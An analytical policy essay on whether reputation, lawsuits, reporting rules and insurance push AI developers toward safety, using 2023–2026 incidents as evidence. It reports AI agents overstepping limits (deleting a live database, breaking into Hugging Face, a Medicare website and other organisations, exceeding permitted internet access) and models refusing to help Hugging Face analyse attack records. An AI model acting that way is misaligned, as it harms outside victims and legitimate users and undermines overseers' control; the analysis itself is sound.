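In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers let outside evaluators work inside their companies, that the industry coordinate on the pace of progress, and that governments cooperate globally. According to the news agency ANI, Anthropic committed to the first proposal on its own. OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed with the aim and promised to match that commitment, and Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right". But Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary, and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns,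 as ETV Bharat reported.

The commitment that Anthropic made alone, and that OpenAI matched within days, is the one that needn't slow either company down much. Neither promised to slow down by itself. This fits the calculation above, in which each firm loses far less if the firms wait together than if it waits alone. A pause could also suit whoever is ahead, though companies that expect to lead for years have less need to ask for one.

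Developers have sometimes stopped work voluntarily, particularly after an accident. A pause is easier to explain to investors then, because the danger is no longer hypothetical.

### Safety as a selling point

Some developers, Anthropic most of all, have made safety part of their brand. In Klein and Leffler's terms, the money they spend on building a reputation for caution is collateral. A hospital that chose Anthropic because it seemed careful has more reason to leave after a scandal than one that chose the cheapest model. Such a company may also gain less from rushing, since some of its customers pay for its caution.

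This should raise f, but f can't exceed 100%. In the release example, a developer certain to lose its entire $500 billion in a catastrophe would still have an expected loss of only $0.5 billion, half of what it gains by releasing early. A brand could change the decision where the gain is smaller or an accident is more likely, but it would do little to deter a developer from taking a 1 in 1,000 risk of catastrophe.

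The revision of February 2026 also tested, on a small scale, whether buyers punish a safety brand for breaking a promise. It drew unfavourable headlines, but Anthropic's annualised revenue had reportedly passed $65 billion by the end of July. The company gained far more customers than it may have lost over the change. Most of them were probably buying help with writing and programming, which the pledge didn't affect. The pledge mainly protected strangers, and customers have little reason to leave a company over harm to strangers, as with polluters.

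### Founders and staff who care about more than money

So far we have assumed that the developer cares only about its value, which is unfair to many of the people who run and staff these companies. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly because they wanted to give safety more weight. They also set up a trust whose members own no shares in the company and can choose a majority of its directors. In 2024 the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although by his account this put at risk shares worth about 85% of his family's wealth. OpenAI later dropped the condition.

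Such motives don't have to be very strong to matter. In the release example, reputation alone makes each dollar of harm to strangers a 3-cent loss to the founder. A founder who controls the company would wait if she counted it as a 17-cent loss. If most founders of AI companies care that much about strangers, conscience is a far stronger safeguard than the fear of losing customers.

Founders don't always make the final decision, though. Investors who have paid for growth and staff who hold shares can press them to move faster. Hired managers might have the opposite effect. *Agency Problems and Risk Taking at Banks* (Demsetz, Saidenberg and Strahan, 1997) argues that they can be more cautious than a bank's owners would like, which may offset the owners' appetite for risk. A company run by founders with large shareholdings has less of this protection, so its safety depends more on what those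 founders believe.

A founder who cares about strangers may also conclude that she ought to release her model. Suppose it would add 0.1% to the chance of a catastrophe and a careless rival's model would add 0.2%. If releasing first leads the rival to hold back, she halves the risk. If the rival releases anyway, the risk rises to about 0.3%. Anthropic's argument that pausing alone could make the world less safe depends on how its rivals would respond, and there is little public evidence about that. Releasing serves the founder's commercial interest in both cases, so customers and regulators can't tell from the decision alone whether she acted out of conscience or for money.

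## What have AI developers lost after their systems failed?

Six failures between 2023 and 2026 allow a rough check on the inequality, because outsiders know when each one happened and some of what followed. In October 2023 a car in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, which General Motors (GM) owned. The taxi hit her and dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that sells software to car rental firms. Starting that month, Anthropic's models broke into three outside organisations during tests of the models' hacking ability. An incident in May involved Google's Gemini. In June an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a website with statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. In July a large group of OpenAI's agents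 attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during another hacking test.

| Failure | When it happened | When someone discovered it | When the public learned of it | Who made it public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise taxi drags a pedestrian | 2 October 2023 | Within a day | 24 October 2023 | California's vehicle regulator |
| Coding agent deletes PocketOS's database | April 2026 | At once | Within days | PocketOS's founder |
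| Anthropic's models break into three organisations | From April 2026 | By 30 July | 30 July | Anthropic |
| Incident involving Google's Gemini | May 2026 | By September | September | Journalists, then Google |
| OpenAI agent breaks into the Medicare website | 19 June 2026 | By 12 August | Late September | Australia's prime minister |
| OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face | 11–13 July 2026 | During the attack | 16 July (OpenAI's role on 21 July) | Hugging Face, then OpenAI |

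### Tracing the failure to the developer

None of these failures stayed hidden for much more than four months. At a discount rate of 15% a year, k is still about 0.95 after four months, so delay hardly weakened the deterrent. We can't use the table to estimate d, the chance that people trace a failure to its developer, because it leaves out failures that nobody traced. But the cases in it suggest that d depends heavily on who is looking.

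Hugging Face caught the attack itself. It published an account on 16 July without knowing who was responsible and, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, had reported the break-in to law enforcement. According to OpenAI's own dates, set out in Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 16 July to ask about the attack but realised only on 20 July that its own models had carried it out. OpenAI (2026) announced this the next day. The models had apparently been loose on the internet for several days before someone stopped them, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*.

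The Medicare break-in took far longer to come out. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) takes its dates from documents that a minister released to the Australian parliament. OpenAI's security team had recorded the break-in by 12 August, 54 days after it happened, after searching billions of test and training runs. The team waited another 29 days to tell the agency that runs Medicare, and did so by emailing an inbox for tips from the public. Staff saw the email during a daily check the next afternoon. The prime minister's office heard nine days after OpenAI sent the email. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had met Australia's deputy prime minister on 1 September without mentioning the break-in, according to Antena 3's *Culmea ironiei*, a Romanian summary of reporting by Guardian Australia.

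OpenAI came forward about the Hugging Face attack within a day, when the victim had already gone to the police and the press, but took four weeks to come forward about the Medicare break-in, which nobody else knew about. A firm that weighed its chances of exposure would behave like this, but there are also more innocent explanations. The Hugging Face attack was much more serious, and the Medicare break-in was one finding in an enormous review. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary hearing that the company should have informed those affected much sooner.

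The review found many more cases. On 28 July OpenAI reported only a small number of lesser incidents besides the Hugging Face attack. The agent had already broken into the Medicare website by then, but OpenAI didn't know. TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026) reports that by 26 September OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents. CNA's *OpenAI alerts more than 100 groups about rogue AI agent activity* reports that it was still searching about 50 petabytes of data. Some of these organisations may have noticed something themselves. For the rest, d would have been close to zero if OpenAI had not looked, so a developer that searches less thoroughly will have a cleaner record.

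OpenAI also limited what outsiders examined. It asked METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks, to analyse the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period covers the attack but not the following week, when OpenAI was working out that its own models were responsible. Companies still decide for themselves whether to disclose such incidents, as Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI* points out, although both OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian parliament they would welcome a duty to report them.

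PocketOS easily discovered that its data was gone, but it had several companies to blame. The agent ran in a tool made by Cursor, used Anthropic's Claude model, and deleted data stored by Railway, a cloud company. PocketOS's founder directed most of his public criticism at Cursor and Railway. If other customers did the same, Anthropic's d for this failure was low. This is similar to Tsoy's model of the travel agency and its chatbot, although there the blame went only to the agency.

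### Customers

OpenAI's sales seem to have grown quickly after the Hugging Face attack. Press reports in mid-August put its run rate (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) at over $40 billion, and in late September Axios, citing unnamed sources, put it near $70 billion. OpenAI did not respond when Reuters asked about the later figure, and the two figures may not measure quite the same thing. If both are right, sales rose by as much as three quarters in under seven weeks.

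Anthropic's figures look more like those of a company whose growth suffered. It earned $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. Third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, up 45% on the second quarter, according to the blogger thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. These figures imply that revenue grew about 145% in the second quarter, so the growth rate fell by more than two thirds in the quarter when Anthropic disclosed its three break-ins.

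But thezvi attributes the slowdown to weaker models, customers' dislike of the way Anthropic retained data from one of them, and perhaps the season. He also thinks Anthropic lost ground to OpenAI during those months. OpenAI's agents had done more damage, so if customers had been punishing failures, they should have moved toward Anthropic.

One reason they didn't may be that both companies' models broke into outside systems during tests, not while working for customers. OpenAI emphasised this in its July statement, saying that it had switched off its usual safeguards for the test and that the unreleased model was a research prototype it had never meant to sell. A bank that uses OpenAI's agents could reasonably conclude that they are safer than the prototype. Any developer would want its customers to believe this, but it may be true.

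In a 2025 survey of technical leaders by Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, only 11% had changed their supplier of AI models in the previous year. Most had moved to a newer model from the same company, and those who switched suppliers mainly wanted better performance.

Hugging Face did switch to a different model during the attack, but because of the American models' safeguards. It needed help analysing records of the attack and first tried two of Anthropic's models, which refused because the records contained real attack commands, according to Tom's Hardware. It then used an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Anthropic lost some business from a legitimate user because of a safeguard against misuse.

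A much larger dispute over safeguards put Anthropic's government sales at risk. In February 2026 President Trump said he had told federal agencies to stop using its technology, because the company would not allow all lawful uses of its models, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Department of War then declared Anthropic a risk to its supply chain. A district court largely sided with the company in August, but in September a divided appeals panel upheld the designation. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic has warned investors that the dispute could seriously harm its reputation and lead customers to delay or forgo purchases. Here the reputational pressure came from a powerful customer that wanted fewer restrictions.

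Reputation should have worked best when AI systems deleted customers' data, because other customers could easily imagine losing their own, and there is some sign that it did. In July 2025 an agent made by the coding platform Replit deleted the live database of an investor, Jason Lemkin, who described the loss publicly. Replit's chief executive apologised, and within days the company was separating customers' live data from the data its agents could change. Two months later investors valued Replit at $3 billion. Like CrowdStrike after its faulty update, Replit had fixed a fault that threatened its customers and kept growing.

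### Investors

Anthropic went public in November 2026, less than four months after it disclosed the break-ins. It sold shares at $83, above its planned range of $70 to $78, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026). The shares closed 17% above the offer price on their first day (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). Including shares promised to staff, the company was worth about $1.5 trillion at the offer price and about $1.75 trillion at the close.

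Anthropic had warned these investors of risks on 93 of the 335 pages in the share-sale document it published on 26 October. SpaceX, which sold shares in June, used 38 pages, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Anthropic warned that safety incidents could damage its reputation and business, and that a serious incident at any leading developer could damage the whole industry's reputation. AI developers therefore share a collective reputation, and one developer's carelessness could reduce the value of the others. The careless developer would have no financial reason to consider its rivals' losses.

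These warnings are weak evidence that managers fear for the company's reputation. American companies list every risk they can think of, partly because investors can sue over the ones they leave out. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the filing gives the public little information about the risks they face. The gap reflects the difference between V and H, because the law requires a company to tell investors how it might lose its value. A catastrophe that cost strangers $5 trillion would appear in the filing mainly as a threat to the share price.

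Anthropic's share price may not reflect the worst outcomes. The company told investors that advanced AI could endanger humanity, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the probability of AI destroying humanity at between 10% and 25%. Investors who believed him would still have little reason to pay less for the shares. As thezvi observes, if everyone dies, Anthropic's shares would do no worse than its bonds. The same is true of anything else an investor might have bought. A 10% chance that Anthropic alone collapses should lower its share price by about 10%, but a 10% chance of human extinction needn't lower it at all relative to other investments.

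Investors can also do little except sell. Anthropic's founders jointly control a single share that carries 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters, so other shareholders can't force the company to be more careful or less careful.

Share prices have sometimes moved sharply after an AI system made a mistake. In February 2023 Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost about $100 billion of market value in a day, nearly 8%, after journalists noticed that an advertisement for its new chatbot, Bard, showed it giving a wrong answer about a telescope. The error hurt nobody, but investors were probably worried that Google was falling behind Microsoft and OpenAI, which had just announced a rival search product. The fall suggests that investors watch for any sign that a company's products are worse than its competitors'.

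### Regulators and governments

Cruise lost its robotaxi business, mainly because of action by officials. Its staff knew within a day that one of its taxis had dragged a pedestrian, but California's vehicle regulator said the company had not properly disclosed this. On 24 October 2023 the regulator suspended Cruise's driverless permits, and two days later Cruise stopped its driverless cars across the country. The chief executive resigned in November. In December Cruise dismissed nine executives and cut about 900 jobs, a quarter of its staff. GM stopped funding the robotaxi business a year later, after spending more than $10 billion on it.

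Losing its permits and losing GM's support each cost Cruise far more than the penalties and compensation it paid. It paid $112,500 to a state commission, $1.5 million to the federal road safety agency and $500,000 to settle a criminal charge over a false report. It also reportedly paid the pedestrian between $8 million and $12 million.

So f reached 100% for a robotaxi business after an accident that injured one person, who was not a customer. Cruise's main rival, Waymo, ran similar cars in the same city and kept its permits, so officials were responding to Cruise's conduct and not to robotaxis in general. But Cruise was already losing a lot of money each year, and GM said it was closing the business because of cost and growing competition. A profitable company might have survived the suspension. Cruise was also unusually exposed because it needed a permit to operate, whereas developers of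 general-purpose models mostly don't need one to sell them.

Australia treated OpenAI much more mildly. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the agent's break-in violated no existing law. The police did not investigate because nobody had formally reported a crime. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese described the break-in as minor. OpenAI is not expected to face any consequences, although the government has promised stricter laws. SBS News' *OpenAI apologises for AI models that breached Australian government websites* (2026) reports that OpenAI had apologised by the end of September.

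In the United States, Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack in September. On 30 September an official of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. But Axios reported that the FTC inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed the attack, so we can't count it as a penalty for the attack. The FTC may also consider events since the inquiry began, which would make it more damaging for the companies with the worst records.

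### Insurers and staff

Anthropic told investors that a catastrophic incident could do more harm than any one insurer, and perhaps the whole insurance industry, could cover, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Some insurers had begun to pull back from covering AI before the incidents of 2026. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, issued optional exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026. A business whose insurer adopts them will have to bear some of its AI losses, which should make it choose its AI supplier more carefully, at least where the risk is to its own operations.

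Anthropic could pay for a moderate disaster without insurance. At the end of June, even before it sold shares, it held about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments, more than six times the $20 billion bill that Trout considered. But it has also promised to spend nearly $900 billion on computing, according to The Korea Times. If a catastrophe bankrupted Anthropic, the victims would have to share whatever was left with its computing suppliers, who would have claims for their broken contracts.

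Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* reports that in September an Anthropic researcher resigned and warned that the leading developers were "gambling with our lives". A colleague then publicly put the chance that AI would cause human extinction above 10%. The researcher who resigned was objecting to the race to build more powerful systems, not to a particular failure. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the time, and one departure matters little unless others follow. But the resignation attracted a great deal of attention, which may make it harder for developers to recruit people who share these worries.

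### What developers gave up voluntarily

The largest costs that outsiders can see after the incidents of 2026 are probably those that the developers imposed on themselves.

| Announced or reported | Developer | What it stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 July | OpenAI | Research on the unreleased model that took part in the Hugging Face attack | No end date |
| 18 August | OpenAI | Some of the training that prepares its latest models for release | Two weeks |
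| 18 August | OpenAI | Its largest planned training run of this kind | Until 28 August |
| 31 August | Anthropic | Hacking tests run by outside parties, and some riskier kinds of training | Several weeks for the training |
| 25 September | OpenAI | All other training, testing and use of its most capable models that involves tools | Until it is confident in additional safeguards |
| 28 September | OpenAI | The release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | No new date |

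OpenAI described the August pauses in *Path to Astra*, a post about preparing its most capable model for release. The Press Trust of India reported that an agent triggered the September pause by going beyond its permitted internet access during training on 20 September. The Associated Press instead tied the pause to agents that had probed American government websites over the summer. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised tasks in internal tests.

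Nobody has published the cost of these pauses. If a two-week pause delayed a new model by two weeks, and that model would bring in an extra $10 billion a year, the delay would cost about $400 million in revenue. For comparison, Hugging Face asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing after the attack, and OpenAI had not agreed by 27 July (Constantin, 2026, *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI*). OpenAI may also have lost its technical lead by holding back GPT-6.1 Astra. In late October, thezvi judged that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was clearly the best model available and would remain so at least until OpenAI's next versions.

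The pauses fit the theory of reputation fairly well. A customer may forgive one break-in as bad luck, but a fourth or fifth suggests carelessness, so each new visible failure threatens to hurt the developer more than the last and gives it more reason to stop and fix the cause. But OpenAI's managers may also have feared new laws, or been alarmed by what their agents had done, and outsiders can't tell from the pauses alone which motive was strongest.

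The August measures may have made OpenAI quicker to notice problems. OpenAI took 54 days to record the Medicare break-in, but it stopped the training run of 20 September and reported the incident within five days. The measures did not prevent that incident, though, and it is too early to tell how much they reduced the chance of a serious one.

The developers are still reluctant to pause for long on their own. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports that, on the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei promised the company would take as long as necessary to be confident that its systems were safe, and would "not bend to either business or political pressure". But thezvi reads the share-sale document as a sign that Anthropic will not slow down unless the rest of the industry does too. The two may be compatible, since a company can delay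 one model until it is safe and still refuse a general slowdown.

### Why this record cannot settle the question

OpenAI's reported growth is fast enough to hide a large loss of customers. If the company had lost a tenth of its revenue through distrust, its run rate in late September would have been $70 billion instead of about $78 billion, and outsiders would have seen either figure as a success. OpenAI also began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, between the two reported figures. Both figures date from after the Hugging Face attack, so they can't show whether growth slowed when OpenAI disclosed the attack.

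Researchers would normally compare OpenAI with a similar developer that had no incident, but Anthropic and Google both had incidents of their own within months. This may also have protected all three, because a customer who distrusted one of them could not switch to a supplier that had comparable models and no incident, except perhaps some smaller or Chinese developers. Business customers often sign contracts for a year or more, so some may not leave until 2027.

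The harms were also too small to show what would happen after a catastrophe. Hugging Face's co-founder Thomas Wolf said that the agents had stolen no critical data, according to ETN's *Hugging Face joutui torjumaan tekoälyhyökkäystä avoimella kielimallilla*. The $100 million that Hugging Face requested is about 0.01% of OpenAI's value of $852 billion in March. Customers who stay after an incident this small might still leave a developer whose agents had disabled payments across a continent.

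Harms this small allow a different check on the theory. If OpenAI had stood to lose only 0.1% of its value through distrust, the loss would have been about $850 million, eight times what Hugging Face asked for. Reputation should therefore have given OpenAI more than enough reason to prevent the attack. Prevention may not have required a scientific breakthrough either, since the security specialist Jake Williams told TechCrunch that the incident was a failure of control, not a demonstration of the models' ability. Perhaps OpenAI's managers didn't foresee the attack, in which case having more value at stake would not have helped much. Or perhaps they expected customers to be forgiving, and so far they seem to have been right.

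Event studies could eventually give a better estimate of f, but OpenAI had no share price at the time of its failures and Anthropic has had one only since 19 November 2026. Even with a share price, small effects, such as the average 2% loss after harmful environmental events, will be hard to detect. Anthropic's shares fell 13% on their first day of trading, from $111.50 at the open to about $97 at the close, without any news of an accident.

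## What could make up the shortfall?

In the running example, a safeguard that prevents $4.5 billion of expected harm a year is worth $135 million a year to a $500 billion developer if everyone immediately learns who caused the accident. If people trace the accident only half the time and take five years to do it, the safeguard is worth $34 million a year to the developer. A remedy can make tracing more likely or faster (d and k), or increase what the developer loses (f × V). It can also work without relying on reputation, by charging the developer for the risk before any accident or by forbidding a release until the safeguard is in place.

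### When one accident hurts every developer

In March 1979 a reactor at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania partly melted down. It released little radiation, but the public and regulators turned against the whole American nuclear industry, which became less profitable and expanded more slowly. Trout thinks an "AI Three Mile Island" could do the same to AI developers or, in the extreme, make the industry collapse.

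Each developer therefore has some reason to care how safe its rivals are. Suppose there are five developers worth $500 billion each, and a catastrophe costs the responsible one 30% of its value and each of the others 10%. The other four lose $200 billion in total. If all five made decisions as a single company, the safeguard would be worth $315 million a year to them, compared with $135 million to one developer acting alone. That is still less than a third of the safeguard's $1 billion cost, and 7% of the harm it prevents.

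Without an agreement, each developer can also free-ride. A firm that cuts corners keeps all the savings and still benefits from the trust that careful rivals have earned for the industry. It may gain customers when a rival has an accident, if the public blames the rival rather than AI in general.

Good intentions don't remove the problem. The developer that most underestimates a danger is the most likely to release the model, as in the winner's curse. Trout calls this the "unilateralist's curse" when the developers mean well. If each of ten developers independently has a 5% chance of wrongly judging a dangerous model safe, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will.

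### What nuclear operators and chemical companies did

After Three Mile Island, American nuclear operators decided that they were "hostages of each other". In December 1979 they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to police themselves. INPO inspects plants, grades them and spreads good practice, relying mostly on peer pressure. Operators also set up a jointly owned insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL). NEIL only covers INPO members and uses INPO's inspections to help set premiums.

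The federal regulator also backs INPO and can revoke an operator's licence. According to Trout, INPO once got a plant owner's chief executive and chief operating officer dismissed by passing damning information to the regulator. He calls INPO an unusually effective case of self-regulation. It is hard to say how much of the improvement in safety INPO caused, because the regulator tightened its own rules over the same period. Both also missed the corrosion at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where workers found in 2002 that acid had eaten almost all the way through the steel lid of the reactor.

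Nuclear operators could cooperate more easily than AI developers can. Most were regional monopolies, so they could share safety methods and criticise each other's plants without helping or attacking a competitor. AI developers compete for the same customers, and antitrust law may make them wary of agreeing on how fast to release models. Trout sees the beginnings of an AI equivalent of INPO in the Frontier Model Forum, which leading AI developers founded in 2023, but thinks it has a very long way to go.

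A shared reputation can also encourage companies to hide each other's failures. When the owner of Three Mile Island sued the reactor's manufacturer, damaging facts about both began to come out. Other plant owners pressed the two companies to settle, and the case ended abruptly.

The chemical industry tried self-regulation with weaker enforcement. In December 1984, gas from a Union Carbide pesticide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India. American chemical companies responded in 1988 with Responsible Care, a set of safety and environmental codes that every member of their trade association had to adopt. At first, no outsider checked whether members followed the codes, and the association didn't expel those that fell short.

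Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation programme, gave careless and careful companies the same membership status. Andrew King and Michael Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, used toxic release records to compare its members with other chemical companies. Members improved no faster, and there was some evidence that they improved more slowly.

Stephen Finger and Shanti Gamper-Rabindran (2013) estimated in *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* that Responsible Care cut accidents at members' plants by about two thirds. In another study, however, they found that it increased pollution. The programme may have worked best where members already had their own reasons to improve, since accidents can hurt a company's own workers and stop production, while routine pollution mostly harms the neighbours.

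### Making failures easier to trace

Even perfect reporting rules would only bring the safeguard's value to the developer back to $135 million a year, unless they also made people angrier, for example by revealing that the developer knew about the danger.

Lawsuits can reveal this kind of evidence. A victim's lawyers have more reason to look for emails, test results and internal objections under a negligence rule, where they must prove carelessness, than under strict liability, where they need not. Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* credits this argument for negligence to the legal scholars Assaf Jacob and Roy Shapira. It also describes a lawsuit by the family of Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself. The family alleges that ChatGPT encouraged him, and that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into one week to release the model a day before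 a Google launch. OpenAI says that it tested the model thoroughly.

Ramakrishnan cites research suggesting that companies fear a lawsuit's damage to their reputations more than the money they might have to pay. But part of that research is about fraud, and event studies of pollution don't show the same thing. Ramakrishnan himself doesn't think the argument is decisive. He would let a victim take her case to a jury by showing that the model clearly malfunctioned, without further proof of carelessness. He expects lawyers to keep looking for proof of carelessness anyway, because it can lead to much larger damages.

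The threat of lawsuits can also make failures harder to trace. A company that tests for a danger creates evidence that it knew about it, so fear of being sued can discourage testing. Ramakrishnan points out that victims of a cyberattack may struggle to prove that the attackers used a particular open-weight model. If the developer had kept the model on its own computers, its logs might have settled the question. Releasing the weights is riskier, but it may therefore protect the developer better from lawsuits.

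Governments have begun to require developers to report serious incidents.

| Law | Deadline for a first report | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, for the most capable general-purpose models | Without undue delay (2 to 15 days under the EU's voluntary code of practice) | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026 | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | $1 million per violation |
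| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

California's law covers few near misses. Most of the incidents it lists are deaths, injuries or catastrophes that have already happened. It also lists cases where a model deceives its developer to escape control in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. OpenAI took 29 days to tell the agency that runs Medicare about its agent's break-in, but the law probably wouldn't have required OpenAI to report it, because nobody was hurt.

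The American fines are also tiny compared with what a developer could gain by staying silent. In the earlier example, a developer that had already caused a catastrophe would gain about $30 billion by cutting its chance of being traced from 50% to 10%, so a $1 million fine wouldn't deter it.

The rules therefore depend heavily on employees who are willing to speak up. California forbids developers to punish safety staff who report a catastrophic danger, and requires the largest developers to provide an anonymous internal channel for reports. A developer that knows its engineers might talk is less likely to expect a danger to stay secret. But employees can only report what they know, and a company can avoid running tests that would reveal a danger, as DuPont did when it put off its study of PFOA.

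Outside auditors can look for problems that a company would prefer not to find, but they may not be fully independent. Ramakrishnan notes that former employees of the leading developers founded many of the organisations that test AI models, and make up much of their staff. He thinks it reasonable to suppose that many still own a stake in their old companies. The testers also need the developers' permission to examine the models, so a tester that publishes an embarrassing report might not be invited back. A law could address both problems by giving auditors a right of access and barring anyone with shares in a developer from auditing it.

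*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) recommends compulsory disclosure of severe AI incidents and a voluntary, anonymous database for other incidents. The database would be modelled on one that NASA runs, to which pilots report near misses. NASA removes the names before it shares the reports, and the aviation regulator generally doesn't penalise pilots who promptly report honest mistakes. An anonymous database helps engineers at other companies learn from a mistake, but customers can't use it to avoid the company that made the mistake. A reporting rule for near misses therefore involves some trade-off between getting honest reports and punishing the developers named in them.

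### Compulsory insurance

A law could require developers to insure themselves against the harm they might cause. A small developer that couldn't pay for the damage from a disaster would then pay for the risk in advance through its premiums.

Trout thinks the success of mandatory insurance would depend on the details of the law. If the law required many companies to buy perhaps $100 million of cover and let insurers exclude catastrophes, insurers would exclude them, and the largest developers would insure themselves through their own subsidiaries. He prefers a law that applies only to the few leading developers and requires at least $2 billion of cover for named catastrophes, including biological weapons and attacks on critical infrastructure. He would also ban developers from insuring themselves through their own subsidiaries, so that an outsider has to examine the risk.

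Existing insurers probably wouldn't sell that much. The insurers Trout spoke to suggested a few companies might offer up to a few hundred million dollars of cover, at a yearly price of 6% to 10% of the maximum payout. He doubts they would offer much more than $500 million. He therefore proposes that governments encourage developers to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, like NEIL. If developers didn't form one, the government could force insurers to pool the risk, which would cost the developers more.

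Trout puts the limit of commercial cover at roughly $20 billion. Even if developers could buy that much, the premium would give a large developer little reason to buy the safeguard. The safeguard lowers the yearly probability of a catastrophe by 0.0009, so it would reduce the insurer's expected payout, and therefore an actuarially fair premium, by $18 million a year. The insurance also wouldn't increase the amount the $500 billion developer has at stake, since it could already pay $20 billion itself. Insurance would help more with a company the size of Mistral in 2025, which could have paid only $6 billion.

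Insurers would probably have to influence large developers through inspections and conditions instead. The legal scholars Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff doubt that insurers can judge how risky a particular AI developer is, since they have struggled to judge cybersecurity risk. Trout replies that insurers can refuse cover to companies that don't take certain precautions. Some insurers already require customers to use a second login check, such as a code sent to a phone.

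The record of insurers as inspectors is mixed. The operators of Three Mile Island had liability insurance from American Nuclear Insurers, which monitored its customers' plants, but the accident still happened. Trout concedes that sceptics have a point, but says it is hard to know how many accidents there would have been without the insurer. He thinks the case suggests that mutual insurers do better, because their customers have a direct interest in one another's safety. Insurers can also help customers avoid blame rather than prevent harm. Schwarcz and Wolff found that cyber insurers hired lawyers who kept damaging information from becoming public, which makes failures harder to trace.

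AI insurers could also face claims from thousands of policyholders at once if a widely used model has a fault. Trout and colleagues report that three companies' models are behind over 80% of deployments. They think insurers could offer cover in the billions by 2030 if they shared data and agreed on standards. For the largest disasters, they expect developers will need a mutual insurer, government support, or catastrophe bonds, whose buyers lose their money if the disaster happens. The AI insurer where Trout works led this research and would gain from a larger market for AI insurance.

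They also warn that a catastrophe with about $100 billion of direct damage could reduce economic output by several trillion dollars if it started a recession and insurers suddenly withdrew cover. Victims can usually claim only for the damage done to them, so a developer could pay every valid claim in full and still bear only a small part of H.

### Charging for the risk in advance

In his 2024 paper, Trout proposes that the government insure AI developers against disasters too large for private insurers and charge each developer a fee that depends on the risk. The developer would pay the fee for each training run above a certain size, whether or not a disaster happened.

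Suppose the risk of a $5 trillion catastrophe is 1 in 1,000 a year, and the government charges the developer the full expected harm of $5 billion a year. The safeguard lowers the risk to 1 in 10,000 and the fee to $500 million. It costs $1 billion and saves the developer $4.5 billion a year in fees, so the developer buys it. The developer's value doesn't affect the result, as long as it can afford the fee.

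The government needs a reliable estimate of the risk, which is hard to get. American nuclear operators used to pay the government an indemnity fee proportional to a plant's maximum power output. Trout points out that this gave them no reason to run the plant more carefully. For AI, he would survey experts every year, including the developers' own, using a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum. It asks people for their own answer and a prediction of what others will say, then pays more for answers that prove more common than people predicted. In theory, each expert does best by answering honestly if most of the others do. Developers would have a reason to understate the risk, so the government could ignore a developer's answers when setting that developer's fee.

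This reveals what the experts believe, but they may not know how much a safeguard reduces the chance of something that has never happened. In the example, the developer will buy the safeguard only if the experts estimate its effect to be at least 22% of its true effect. Trout also recommends basing the fee on the computation used in training. Unless the fee also depends on each developer's precautions, it would encourage developers to train smaller models but not to make them safer, the same problem as with the nuclear fee.

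He would spend the revenue on safety research. Developers would choose projects to support, and the government would add more money to those that attracted more contributors. This would help fund research that benefits every developer but that none wants to pay for alone. In the worst case, where a catastrophe left nobody to compensate, the fee would act as a tax on dangerous models.

### Making rivals pay

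Friedman proposes that the rest of the industry cover what the responsible developer can't pay. Each company's share would depend on how risky it is, judged by measures such as the size of its models and its revenue from AI. American bank regulators use a similar formula to set each bank's deposit insurance premium.

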